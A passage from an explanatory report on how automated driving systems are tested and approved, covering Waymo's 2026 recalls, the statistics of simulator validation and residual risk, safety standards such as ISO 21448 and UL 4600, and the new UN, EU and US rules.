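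Waymo does not say in the report whether it had simulated stopped school buses before the release. The tests may have omitted the situation, or they may have included it and wrongly recorded a pass. The vehicle did stop at first, so a run that ended there would have passed, as would any run judged only by collisions. The collision-avoidance tests would not have helped, because they cover urgent responses to other people's unexpected actions, not behavior around a stationary bus.

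Monitoring on the road found the problem faster than testing before release. Waymo deployed the software widely in mid-September and recorded the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October and fixed it in all vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

### The freeway closures

The entries into closed freeway lanes are harder to excuse as an unforeseen situation, because they continued after Waymo had recalled its vehicles for the same problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and later news reports give this sequence:

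| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Vehicles drive past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, six events in all |
| 18 May | Seven vehicles drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software and resumes freeway driving on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | At least eight more incidents |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software again |
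| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall over closed freeway lanes |

In the first recall, Waymo said its vehicles had entered construction zones in May because the software failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A simulation that supplied the planner with a perfect map of the closure could have revealed the second error but not the first. The June software was meant to correct both errors and to slow the vehicle when it might be in a construction zone.

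Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, lists the autumn incidents, which involved both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system. The June recall had covered only the fifth. Wilkins writes that three vehicles then entered lanes closed off with cones, a few days after the November update. But Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three vehicles entered a closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, the day before the update. If these are the same three vehicles, the dates conflict, and the entries can be used to judge the update only if they happened after it, in which case they would show that it had not solved the problem.

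KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) explains that California's Department of Motor Vehicles based its order on Waymo vehicles repeatedly entering active construction zones despite earlier corrective action. Another factor was a Waymo vehicle that appeared to try to get around a police traffic break. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Its November recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, and one addressed vehicles not staying stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

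Waymo does not mention simulation in its report on the first recall, so the spring failures could again have happened because a test was missing or because a test gave the wrong result. By October, however, the company knew about this kind of situation and had changed its software to handle it. Any checks the June software passed did not predict how it would behave at later closures. The checks may have covered too few layouts of cones and signs, or the simulated closures may have been easier to recognise than real ones.

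### Floods and a pedestrian under the car

Another recall shows why the ability to simulate a situation is not enough. In February 2026, Waymo presented a flooded cul-de-sac among the examples from its generative world model. In May, it submitted NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) because on faster roads its vehicles might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. The fault depended on the type of road, so a test in a cul-de-sac, where vehicles drive slowly, might not have revealed it.

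In the best-known failure of another company's vehicle, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, stopped, and then dragged the pedestrian while trying to pull over. A simulation that ends at the first contact would miss the dragging, and so would the measures that Kusano and colleagues use, because they cover only the impact itself. Cruise has since lost its California permits for both deployment and driverless testing, according to the California State Assembly. The loss of the permits is not evidence of whether Cruise had simulated what its vehicles would do with a person underneath.

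### Why a good record does not validate the simulator

Suppose two developers use different simulators to decide whether to release the same software, and both accept any predicted injury-crash rate below the human one. The predictions are invented, while the other rates come from Waymo's figures:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0.7 | 0.1 |
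| Human benchmark | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Observed after release | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Both developers release the software, and both fleets crash 82% less often than human drivers, but simulator B's prediction was wrong by a factor of nearly seven. Its developer could rely on the next prediction and release software that is worse than a human driver, and no one could detect this risk from the fleet's good record so far.

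Safeguards that do not depend on the simulator also improve a fleet's record, even if the simulator missed the original problem. Waymo restricted freeway driving after the incidents in April and May, expanded its use of remote assistance, and corrected the school-bus fault within weeks. Fleet data cannot show when a simulator wrongly rejects a safe software version, because that version never reaches the road.

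Software updates make a direct comparison difficult but not impossible. To measure an injury-crash rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, a fleet needs about 96 crashes (1.96² divided by 0.2²). At Waymo's rate, that takes about 140 million miles, roughly half of the distance in its latest analysis, and no version stays in use that long. But a developer could record a prediction for each version before its release and add them up:

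predicted crashes = Σ (miles driven by version v) × (crash rate predicted for version v).

This total can be used to test the simulator across many versions combined, but not for any single version. If a simulator had predicted 120 injury crashes over the 271 million miles, chance could not plausibly explain the 185 that occurred. A prediction close to 185 would be good evidence for the simulator, but the developer would still have to compare each type of crash separately, because predicting too many collisions at junctions could cancel out predicting too few on freeways.

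## Which numbers does a safety decision need that are still missing?

Whether to release an ADS depends on how much harm it will do on the road, and testers can measure only part of what goes into that figure. The expected harm per mile is

R = Σ eᵢ fᵢ hᵢ + eᵤ fᵤ hᵤ.

For each known scenario type i, e is the exposure (encounters per mile), f is the chance that the ADS fails in one encounter, and h is the average harm per failure. The last term covers scenario types that nobody has recorded yet.

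*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* multiplies the same three quantities for known scenarios. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW assessed its first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They split the calculation further, into the probabilities of dangerous behaviour, a collision and an injury. Some hazards are continuous, such as when an ADS follows a truck for an hour and could fail at any moment. For these, BMW multiplies the share of driving time spent in that situation by the number of failures per hour.

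| Term | How well testers can measure it now |
|---|---|
| Exposure to known types | Well for common types, from recorded traffic; poorly for rare ones |
| Chance of failure in known types | Precisely in simulation, but with few checks against real failures |
| Harm per failure | Fairly well for impacts, from crash records and injury models; poorly for effects such as a delayed ambulance |
| Exposure to unseen types | Roughly, with Good-Turing estimates |
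| Failures and harm in unseen types | Not at all until a vehicle meets them |

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues point out in a recent conference paper that public US crash reports for ADS vehicles don't include the miles travelled, so outsiders need another source to turn crash counts into rates.

### A calculation with invented inputs

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 simulated encounters from the known types at their natural frequencies, and the ADS completes them all without a failure. By the 3/n rule, the failure probability per simulated encounter is below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. If the simulator reveals only a quarter of real failures, the upper bound on the real probability could be four times as high, or 12 in 10,000.

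Suppose also that 0.5% of real encounters are of unseen types, that the vehicle has one encounter every 20 miles, and that one failure in ten injures someone. All these inputs are invented. They give the following upper limits:

| Assumptions | Failures per 10,000 encounters | Injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect simulator, no unseen types | 3 | 1.5 |
| Simulator reveals a quarter of real failures | 12 | 6 |
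| The same, and the ADS fails in 10% of unseen types | 17 | 8.5 |
| The same, but the ADS fails in all unseen types | 62 | 31 |

The human benchmark in Waymo's figures is 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. The limit in the first row is below that benchmark and the limits in the other rows are above it, although the test results are the same in every row. The true crash rate could be far lower than any of these limits, but the tests can't show that.

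Unseen scenario types would add more failures than the current limit for known types, 12 per 10,000 encounters, if the ADS fails in more than about 24% of encounters with them. Further runs of known scenarios don't reduce this risk. A million runs without a failure would lower the limit for known types to 0.12 per 10,000 encounters, but unseen types could still add up to 50.

### Detection rate and weighted coverage

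The simulator's detection rate is the share of real failures that it reveals, which is a quarter in the example. The earlier comparisons involved small cars or a single manoeuvre, so they don't give this rate for a full-size vehicle across its ODD. The rate also becomes harder to measure as vehicles improve. Showing that a simulator misses fewer than 5% of real failures requires about 60 real failures. If the ADS fails once in 100,000 encounters, collecting 60 failures takes six million real encounters, or 120 million miles at one encounter every 20 miles.

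A safety decision also needs a coverage figure that weights each scenario type by its exposure. In the example this figure is 99.5%, but the remaining 0.5% can cause most of the failures. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) found no published threshold for sufficient coverage. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) adds that the remaining risk is unknown even at 100% coverage, because coverage measures which situations a tester has tried, not how often the system fails.

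### Combining the uncertainties

If a tester uses a surrogate model to estimate a failure rate, the error has three parts:

estimate − real failure rate = surrogate error + sampling error + simulator bias.

More simulated runs reduce the sampling error and can improve the surrogate, but they don't change the simulator's bias. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) argues that doubt about whether a safety claim holds is a form of residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures.

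Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a made-up test campaign. An ADS has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The tester wants 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, but the data support only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises the confidence to 91%. The simulator meets the requirement only after engineers improve it, and the tester then runs 50,000 scenarios.

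The resulting near-miss rate is 2.8%, with a 95% interval of 2.7% to 3.0% that covers only the sampling error in simulation. Adding the permitted difference of two percentage points widens the interval to between about 0.7% and 5.0%. The 500 road scenarios alone give 1.8% to 5.0%, so the 50,000 simulated runs have not lowered the upper limit. Zhao and colleagues also warn that two failure rates can be close even if the failures are very different. If failures are rare, a small road sample will usually contain none, and a simulator that wrongly shows none will seem to match it.

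A simple way to combine the three errors is to find a limit for each. If each limit holds with 98.3% confidence, all three hold together with at least 95% confidence, and their sum limits the total error. Betschinske and colleagues describe this reasoning for two estimates. The method is hard to apply because testers rarely have a limit for the simulator's bias.

Several methods use paired tests, in which the same scenario runs in simulation and in reality. *Prediction-powered inference* takes the average of many simulated results and corrects it by the average difference between the paired real and simulated results. With enough pairs, an inaccurate simulator widens the confidence interval but does not make it invalid. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies this method to robots.

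*Sim2Val* (2025), which uses the control variates described earlier, reports that 138 paired recordings at junctions gave an estimate as precise as one from 807 real recordings alone. However, it estimated the closest distance to another vehicle, not crashes, and the simulated and real distances had a correlation of 0.995.

*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) also includes a surrogate in the calculation. It trains the surrogate on a limited number of tests of the target system, then improves the predictions with many runs on a substitute system that needs fewer resources to test. It estimates the result around one candidate scenario to help choose the next test, but does not estimate the failure rate over all traffic.

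### Acceptance criteria under ISO 21448

A developer needs a limit against which to judge whether an estimate is good enough. The standard ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by limited sensors, poor decisions or gaps in the specification, rather than by faults. Under this standard, developers should set an *acceptance criterion*, the highest tolerable rate of a given harm, and translate it into a test target.

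Betschinske and colleagues work through the standard's example of an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason. In the simplest version, these false brakings may be no more frequent than human drivers' rear-end collisions. This is very strict, because most false brakings hurt nobody. The standard therefore allows a less direct calculation:

permitted false brakings = permitted harm / (P₁ × P₂ × P₃).

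P₁ is the chance that a false braking event happens where it could do harm, P₂ the chance that nobody can then prevent the collision, and P₃ the chance that the collision is severe enough to count. Suppose the limit is one injury per 10 million kilometres, and the three probabilities are 1/10, 1/20 and 1/2. One false braking event per 25,000 kilometres is then acceptable. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence takes 75,000 kilometres, compared with 30 million to demonstrate the injury limit directly.

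The saving depends on three uncertain probabilities. If drivers behind fail to stop in one case in five instead of the assumed one in 20, the permitted rate is four times too high. Betschinske and colleagues note that the calculation ignores this uncertainty and that the system may affect the probabilities.

An ADS can fail in many ways, so its developer has to divide an overall limit among the possible failures. Werling and colleagues complain that ISO 21448 recommends this from level 3 upwards but doesn't clearly explain how. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) proposes separate targets for each class of scenario. *When and How Severely* (2026) gives a rule for driving software that receives noisy sensor data. A scenario passes if the noise stays below a limit specific to that scenario and the share of severe failures stays below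 a cap. A single noise limit for all six scenarios in the study would have been needlessly strict in four of them. The paper leaves open how much risk is acceptable for release.

### When to stop testing

ISO 21448 also contains a stopping rule. If A is the highest acceptable rate, the distance to drive without a single event is

−ln(α) / A,

where α is the chance that a system exactly at the limit passes by luck. With α = 5%, this is the familiar 3/A. The standard doesn't prescribe a confidence level, and choosing 99% instead of 95% raises the distance by about half.

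The rule is valid only if the tester fixes the distance in advance. In the RAND calculation, a fleet had to drive 275 million miles without a death, or 435 million miles with one death. Suppose an operator plans the shorter test, records one death and then decides to continue to 435 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers then has two opportunities to pass, which raises its chance from 5% to about 7.6%. Repeating the test after unsuccessful repairs has a larger effect. If ten successive versions are all exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the chance that at least one passes is 40%.

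*Sequential tests* avoid the first problem. They compare the evidence for an acceptable rate and an unacceptable rate as the data arrive, and stop when the evidence sufficiently favours one. Betschinske and colleagues see the main advantage of these tests as being able to continue after a failure, not reducing the minimum distance. The tester still has to choose both rates, and the test can become impractically long if they are close.

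Stopping when a search finds no new failures is not an adequate substitute for the missing numbers. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing many such faults may improve safety less than repairing one that causes a failure every five years.

### Carrying evidence over to the next version

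After an update, a developer can replay old recordings through the new software. Betschinske and colleagues think this could replace repeated road tests if the developer has validated the replay and changed only the software. New or repositioned sensors require new driving. Replay also has the limits of any open-loop test.

Bayesian statistics allows a developer to count part of the evidence from an earlier version of a system. If the old version drove 100 million miles without a death, the developer might count this as 50 million miles for the new one. But there is no standard method for choosing that fraction. Betschinske and colleagues warn that small changes can alter a system's behaviour considerably, and recommend not counting earlier evidence until such a method exists.

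The missing number is the probability that an update has made something important worse. Even a small probability matters. If an update has a 5% chance of making the crash rate ten times as high and a 95% chance of changing nothing, the expected crash rate is 45% higher than before. The effect can also be indirect. Waymo's school-bus recall followed a change to how the software predicted other road users' intentions.

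### Positive risk balance

Many developers choose human driving as the limit. A *positive risk balance* means that an ADS does less harm than human drivers would in comparable conditions. A German government ethics commission made this a condition for licensing automated vehicles in 2017. BMW's version is

k × (ADS injury rate) < human injury rate,

where k is a safety factor above 1. The condition must hold separately for all injuries, for severe or fatal injuries, and for deaths.

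BMW relies on redundancy to estimate such low rates. In an example by Werling and colleagues, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect the pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. If their errors are independent, the system misses about 1.1 pedestrians in 100,000. Confirming this by testing the complete car would take about 100,000 encounters instead of 1,000.

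The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If fog blinds all three in one encounter out of 10,000, the true rate is about ten times the rate calculated by assuming independence. A sample of 1,000 encounters has only a 10% chance of including such a case. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that no one can claim a method of identifying hazards is complete.

The human side of the comparison is uncertain too. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) note that the death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times that on its safest. They also describe a *risk subsidy*, in which a new car with automatic emergency braking may be safer than the average car even if its automated driving makes it more dangerous than the same car with a human at the wheel. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving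 Car Deployment* (2020) raises the more basic problem of how to decide before deployment whether an automated car will be safer than a human driver.

### Safety performance indicators

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) criticise ISO 21448 for assuming that developers can find enough hazards before release. If there are 10,000 hazards and a vehicle meets each one once in 100 million miles on average, it meets one of them every 10,000 miles, and removing a single hazard hardly changes that rate.

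UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, allows considerable uncertainty to remain at release. It requires *safety performance indicators*, measurements of whether the assumptions in a safety case hold in operation. In the invented example, the developer could track the share of encounters that were of unseen types and restrict the service if that share rose above 0.5%.

Such an indicator works quickly for common events, since 10,000 encounters should include about 50 of unseen types. But to confirm a failure rate below one in a million, the fleet would need three million encounters without a failure, and the public would bear the risk in the meantime. Koopman and Widen note that under UL 4600, whoever writes the safety case defines what "safe" means, so a developer could meet its own indicators by setting limits that others would reject.

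### One total or several limits?

The strongest reason to calculate total risk is that small risks add up. Koopman and Widen observe that car makers usually assess each hazard separately, as ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, permits. A hundred hazards that each cause 2% as much harm as human drivers might each seem tolerable, but together they would cause twice as much harm as human drivers. UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks. A total also lets BMW's engineers calculate which component contributes most to the risk and where more data would reduce the uncertainty.

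Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, accepts a positive risk balance as a minimum but objects to using it alone. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines driverless taxis whose passengers never die but which triple pedestrian deaths. The United States has about 40,000 road deaths a year, including 7,522 pedestrians in 2022. Total deaths would fall to about 22,600, but people who never use the taxis would be in much greater danger.

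*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes how an automated vehicle's position in its lane could subtly shift risk between road users. Over millions of miles, truck drivers could have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, a difference nobody would have consented to.

An average can also hide negligence. Courts don't excuse a driver for running a red light and killing someone just because the driver has saved lives elsewhere, and Koopman and Widen want the same standard for automated vehicles. They also want developers to compare the rate of all crashes with the human rate, as well as the rate of crashes the ADS caused. BMW's calculation leaves out collisions caused by other people's misconduct that the system could not prevent. Koopman and Widen give the example of a fleet that is hit from behind twice as often as human drivers are. The fleet might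 never be to blame, but its unexpected braking could still explain the higher rate.

Koopman therefore proposes several requirements for an ADS, including a positive risk balance, no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group, and compliance with traffic rules. Good performance on one can't compensate for failure on another. The opposing view, which Koopman and Widen attribute to a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves, is that even a 10% reduction in deaths justifies deployment, because more people would die during the wait for better vehicles.

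Separate limits also require more evidence. Pedestrians account for about 19% of US road deaths. A fleet would need to drive about 1.5 billion miles without a pedestrian death to show that it is no more dangerous to pedestrians than human drivers are. Showing the same for the overall death rate would take 275 million miles without any death.

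## What have regulators required?

The UN's forum for vehicle standards, WP.29, voted on 24 June 2026 for rules covering automated driving of every kind, including driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules take two legal forms, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. In March, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and reports after release than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Neither the UN Regulation nor the GTR consists mainly of fixed tests, so the manufacturer and the authority that reviews its safety case have to settle how much testing is enough.

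### Two legal forms

Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty among countries that mostly approve vehicle types before sale. GTR 26 belongs to a 1998 treaty that also includes countries without such a system. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains how their effects differ:

| | Regulation 185 | GTR 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
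| Parties include | EU, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Effect | Binds the countries that apply it, which accept one another's approvals | None until a country writes it into national law |
| Position in early December 2026 | Not yet in force | Established, awaiting national action |

According to a notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to the treaty's parties on 30 July, Regulation 185 counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object by 30 January 2027. It enters into force on the day of its adoption, except in countries that have objected or have said they will not apply it from that day. The regulation therefore cannot enter into force as soon as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* indicated in June, when it reported that the rules would do so in about a month.

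The GTR places no direct duty on manufacturers. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party to the 1998 treaty is supposed to start its own procedure for adopting all or part of the GTR, and a country that finds it cannot do so must give WP.29 the reason in writing. Countries may also set stricter rules. The law firm Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its own regulations (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

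A guidance document will explain how to apply both sets of rules. It gives examples but adds no obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). WP.29 could adopt it in March 2027 under the timetable in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), so Regulation 185 may enter into force before countries have agreed on how to interpret it.

The first interpretations matter because when one country's authority approves an ADS, the other countries that apply Regulation 185 accept the approval. The regulation sets competence requirements for approval authorities, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records the UK's representative explaining that these apply only to the authority that grants an approval. A manufacturer with a weak safety case could therefore apply to the authority least likely to notice the weaknesses.

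### What the manufacturer has to provide

The UN rules cover systems from level 3 upwards. They have five main elements, shown here with an invented example of what each might involve for the motorway cut-in:

| Element | Duty | For the cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Manage safety from development to the end of the vehicle's life, and submit to audits | Name the person who can stop a release after a failed test |
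| Credible test environments | Show that each simulator or track is accurate enough for its use | Compare simulated and measured braking |
| Safety case | Present claims, arguments and evidence that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk | Claim that the ADS handles cut-ins at least as well as a careful driver, and support this with test results |
| Confirmatory tests | Let the assessor check some of the results | Repeat the test with a gap that the assessor chooses |
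| In-service monitoring and reporting | Watch the fleet and report safety problems | Report a serious collision and revise the safety case |

The UN rules require both a management system and a safety case because a company with excellent procedures can still release a faulty product. An auditor of the management system checks whether the company has a sound way of finding hazards and acting on them, while a reviewer of the safety case checks whether one particular ADS is safe enough.

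Most of the performance requirements are qualitative. Sidley lists several from the draft GTR: the ADS must not cause a collision, must respond to relevant objects and events, and must aim to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid. The human-driver standard described earlier is also qualitative. Regulation 157, however, turns a similar standard into a formula for cut-ins.

### Who sets the coverage target?

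The rules do require manufacturers to measure coverage. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, published by a company that sells coverage software, quotes the relevant parts of Regulation 185. They place these duties on the manufacturer:

- Describe how it finds and generates scenarios, using recorded data, expert knowledge and random methods. The scenarios must cover normal driving, critical situations and failures of the system.
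- Describe how it selects scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, including those in which the ADS has to fall back to a safe state, and how it explores the ranges of their parameters.
- Explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", including coverage of the ODD's boundaries.

The assessor then checks whether the virtual, track and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case. According to an annex, coverage can refer to the scenarios tested or to the abilities the ADS demonstrates. In the lane-change test described earlier, for example, a cautious version of the software never changed lanes, so the test covered the scenario but not the ability to change lanes.

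None of the provisions that Foretellix quotes contains a number, and Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft GTR. So although a manufacturer must have a coverage target, it chooses both the measure and the target, and the assessor judges whether they are reasonable. In the three-parameter cut-in, for example, the same 800 runs could cover all of a coarse grid or 10% of a finer one, so a target of 100% means little until the assessor has examined the grid.

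The guidance may not narrow the choice much. In April, the European Commission proposed an explanation of the duty to select scenarios, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). The revision encourages manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios they chose, but it removed references to statistical methods for judging sample size. Without such methods, an assessor can ask why a manufacturer ran 5,000 scenarios but has no agreed way to decide whether that was enough.

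Regulators also haven't settled which road users the scenarios have to include. An annex to the draft regulation lists animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. In May, experts discussed whether animals should count as "other road users", and some asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the question to a later meeting.

The rules still require road testing as one of three kinds of evidence, so Foretellix goes further than the provisions it quotes when it says that miles driven are not evidence. Miles driven can also be used to estimate a failure rate, which a coverage percentage cannot.

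### Combining simulated, track and road evidence

Because the assessor looks at the combined coverage, a manufacturer can use one kind of test to fill gaps left by another, but only if the manufacturer states where each kind is valid. An amendment submitted for the June vote therefore requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain (the whole set of models and programs that produces a simulated result) and identify its limitations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

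Suppose a manufacturer has compared its simulated brakes with real ones only on dry roads. It then simulates 1,000 cut-ins, half of them on a wet road. If the documentation limits the toolchain to dry roads, the 500 wet runs fall outside its scope, and the manufacturer has to test wet cut-ins on a track or improve the simulator. If the documentation omits this limit, all 1,000 runs appear to count. The assessor could discover the omission by asking for the braking measurements behind the wet-road model.

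### Confirmatory tests

Assessors can use tests as well as documents. Under the GTR, each country decides whether to require confirmatory tests. The European Commission's proposed guidance for Regulation 185, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, lets the assessor derive test scenarios from the description of the ADS, its safety concept and the claims in the safety case. The tests may take place in simulation, within the limits of the toolchain. They may also place the vehicle at the edge of its ODD or outside it, to check that it detects this.

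Another proposal, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let the assessor identify situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request tests of them. The assessor could also vary the starting conditions or parameter ranges of tests the manufacturer has already run. This would make it harder for a manufacturer to pass by tuning the software to a few known scenarios.

A handful of confirmatory tests still provides little evidence about rare failures. If a system fails in 5% of cut-ins, ten randomly chosen cut-ins have about a 40% chance of including at least one failure. If it fails in one cut-in out of 1,000, the chance is about 1%. Confirmatory tests are more useful for checking whether the manufacturer reported its results honestly and whether they can be reproduced. If the manufacturer reports that the cars came within 7.5 metres of each other and the assessor measures 3 metres,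 the assessor has learned something about the simulator's accuracy, even though the system passed both tests.

The rules for assessors also need revision. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK submitted a list in September of places where Regulation 185 sets a duty without matching instructions for the assessor, or gives instructions without a matching duty. The UK asked whether to correct the assessment section, simplify it or remove it.

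### Reporting after release

After release, the manufacturer must notify the authority promptly of critical events, report other significant events within a short period, and describe broader trends in periodic reports. The vehicle must store data about its automated driving. The amendment on toolchains also requires image recording from seven seconds before to seven seconds after the relevant moment.

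Reporting thresholds will influence what regulators learn. Those in the January draft of the GTR included injuries that needed medical attention and damage that required towing. Waymo's school-bus violations caused neither, so a regulator who received only reports of such injuries or damage would not have heard of them.

European Commission researchers are looking for measurements that give earlier warning. They tested several on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, and presented the results to the UN working group in October. Distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883), and time to collision did so about 83% of the time (0.832). As with other near-miss measures, these results may not apply to crashes that an ADS causes.

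### The EU's rules for driverless vehicles

The European Union already had rules for driverless vehicles when WP.29 voted. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 covers vehicles that drive themselves within a predefined area, on a predefined route between two hubs, or in a car park. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add Regulation 185 to its approval system soon.

The European Commission defines unreasonable risk more precisely than the UN's general standard does. Under its definition, a risk is unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. A manufacturer can at least try to calculate this. But Koopman objects that limits on overall risk can hide greater danger to one group, such as pedestrians.

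The EU regulation also sets out how a manufacturer must establish the credibility of its virtual toolchain. In outline, the steps are:

1. *Management.* Record every version of the toolchain, and show that the people who build and use it have the necessary expertise.
2. *Data.* Trace the measurements that went into building, calibrating and checking the models.
3. *Description.* State what the toolchain is for, what it assumes, where it stops being valid, and how much an error in it could affect safety.
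4. *Verification.* Check that the software correctly calculates what its designers intended, estimate the numerical errors, and find out which inputs change the result most.
5. *Validation.* Choose quantities such as stopping distance, compare simulated values with real measurements, and check whether the differences stay within a stated limit.
6. *Uncertainty.* Estimate the errors that remain and their effect on the test results.

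Verification and validation catch different errors. Verification should reveal a mistyped braking formula without the use of a real vehicle. If the formula is correct but assumes tyres with too much grip, only validation against real braking will show the error.

The accuracy limit in the fifth step can determine whether a simulator passes validation. In the earlier example with brakes that were 10% too strong, the simulated vehicle needed a gap of 16.4 metres to avoid a collision and the real one needed 17.5. A manufacturer that permits an error of 1 metre has to correct the simulator. With a limit of 1.5 metres, the simulator passes, although it predicts no collision at a gap of 17 metres, where the real vehicle would collide. Under these steps, the manufacturer must state its limit, so the authority can challenge it.

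Approval under the EU regulation cannot rest solely on simulation, even if the toolchain is credible. The regulation's report format has a heading where the authority can record minimum coverage thresholds, but the size of each threshold still needs a justification.

### Fixed tests for automated parking

The EU has added a list of fixed scenarios for one narrow use, automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and later returns to its user. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the 2022 rules in March and set detailed requirements for these systems. Manufacturers of driverless vehicles could previously use simplified approval for up to 1,500 registrations of each type per year. The European Commission decided to lift that limit for valet parking first because the technology was ready for large-scale production.

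The scenarios include leaving a parking space while another car has right of way, and stopping for a person or object that was hidden from view. In another test, the assessor blocks the car's path with the smallest road user that the system can detect. Positions include behind a curve, at the top and bottom of ramps, and in the middle of a parking space. The manufacturer selects the scenarios relevant to its ODD. The approval authority sets the pass-or-fail criteria and may require more scenarios.

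The parking system must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in its direction of travel. This would be impossible on a motorway, but cars can drive slowly in a car park. The regulation permits speeds up to 30 km/h. At that speed, a car that reacts after 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 10 metres to stop, compared with about 2 metres at 10 km/h. The manufacturer has to set the maximum speed to suit each car park, so one with many pillars and blind corners will need a lower limit.

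### The United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, investigates, and orders a recall if it finds a defect or a breach. The standards must be objective, which usually means a defined test and a measurable limit. None yet covers how well an automated driving system drives. On 3 June 2026, NHTSA published 14 final rules removing obsolete text from the standards and related regulations, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), but these concerned matters such as roof strength.

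NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving ADSs and level 2 systems, and is seeking approval to renew this requirement with changes (NHTSA, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance. The planned topics include safety cases, testing methods and driving through work zones, and the public can comment until 31 July 2027.

In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act. The bill would expand NHTSA's authority over vehicles with an automated driving system and is meant to replace differing state rules with a clearer federal framework.

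States have more direct control over driverless services than the federal government does. California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment. In November, the state used its powers to bar Waymo from freeways without having to prove that the software breached a federal standard. A permit system lets a state respond quickly to a problem on the road, but it does not provide the missing measurements needed to decide on the first release.

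### China, the United Kingdom and Japan

China has been preparing a national regulation alongside the UN rules. In January, its representative told the UN working party that the Chinese text was based on the draft GTR but had additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A manufacturer that satisfies the GTR may therefore have to meet further requirements before it can sell the vehicle in China.

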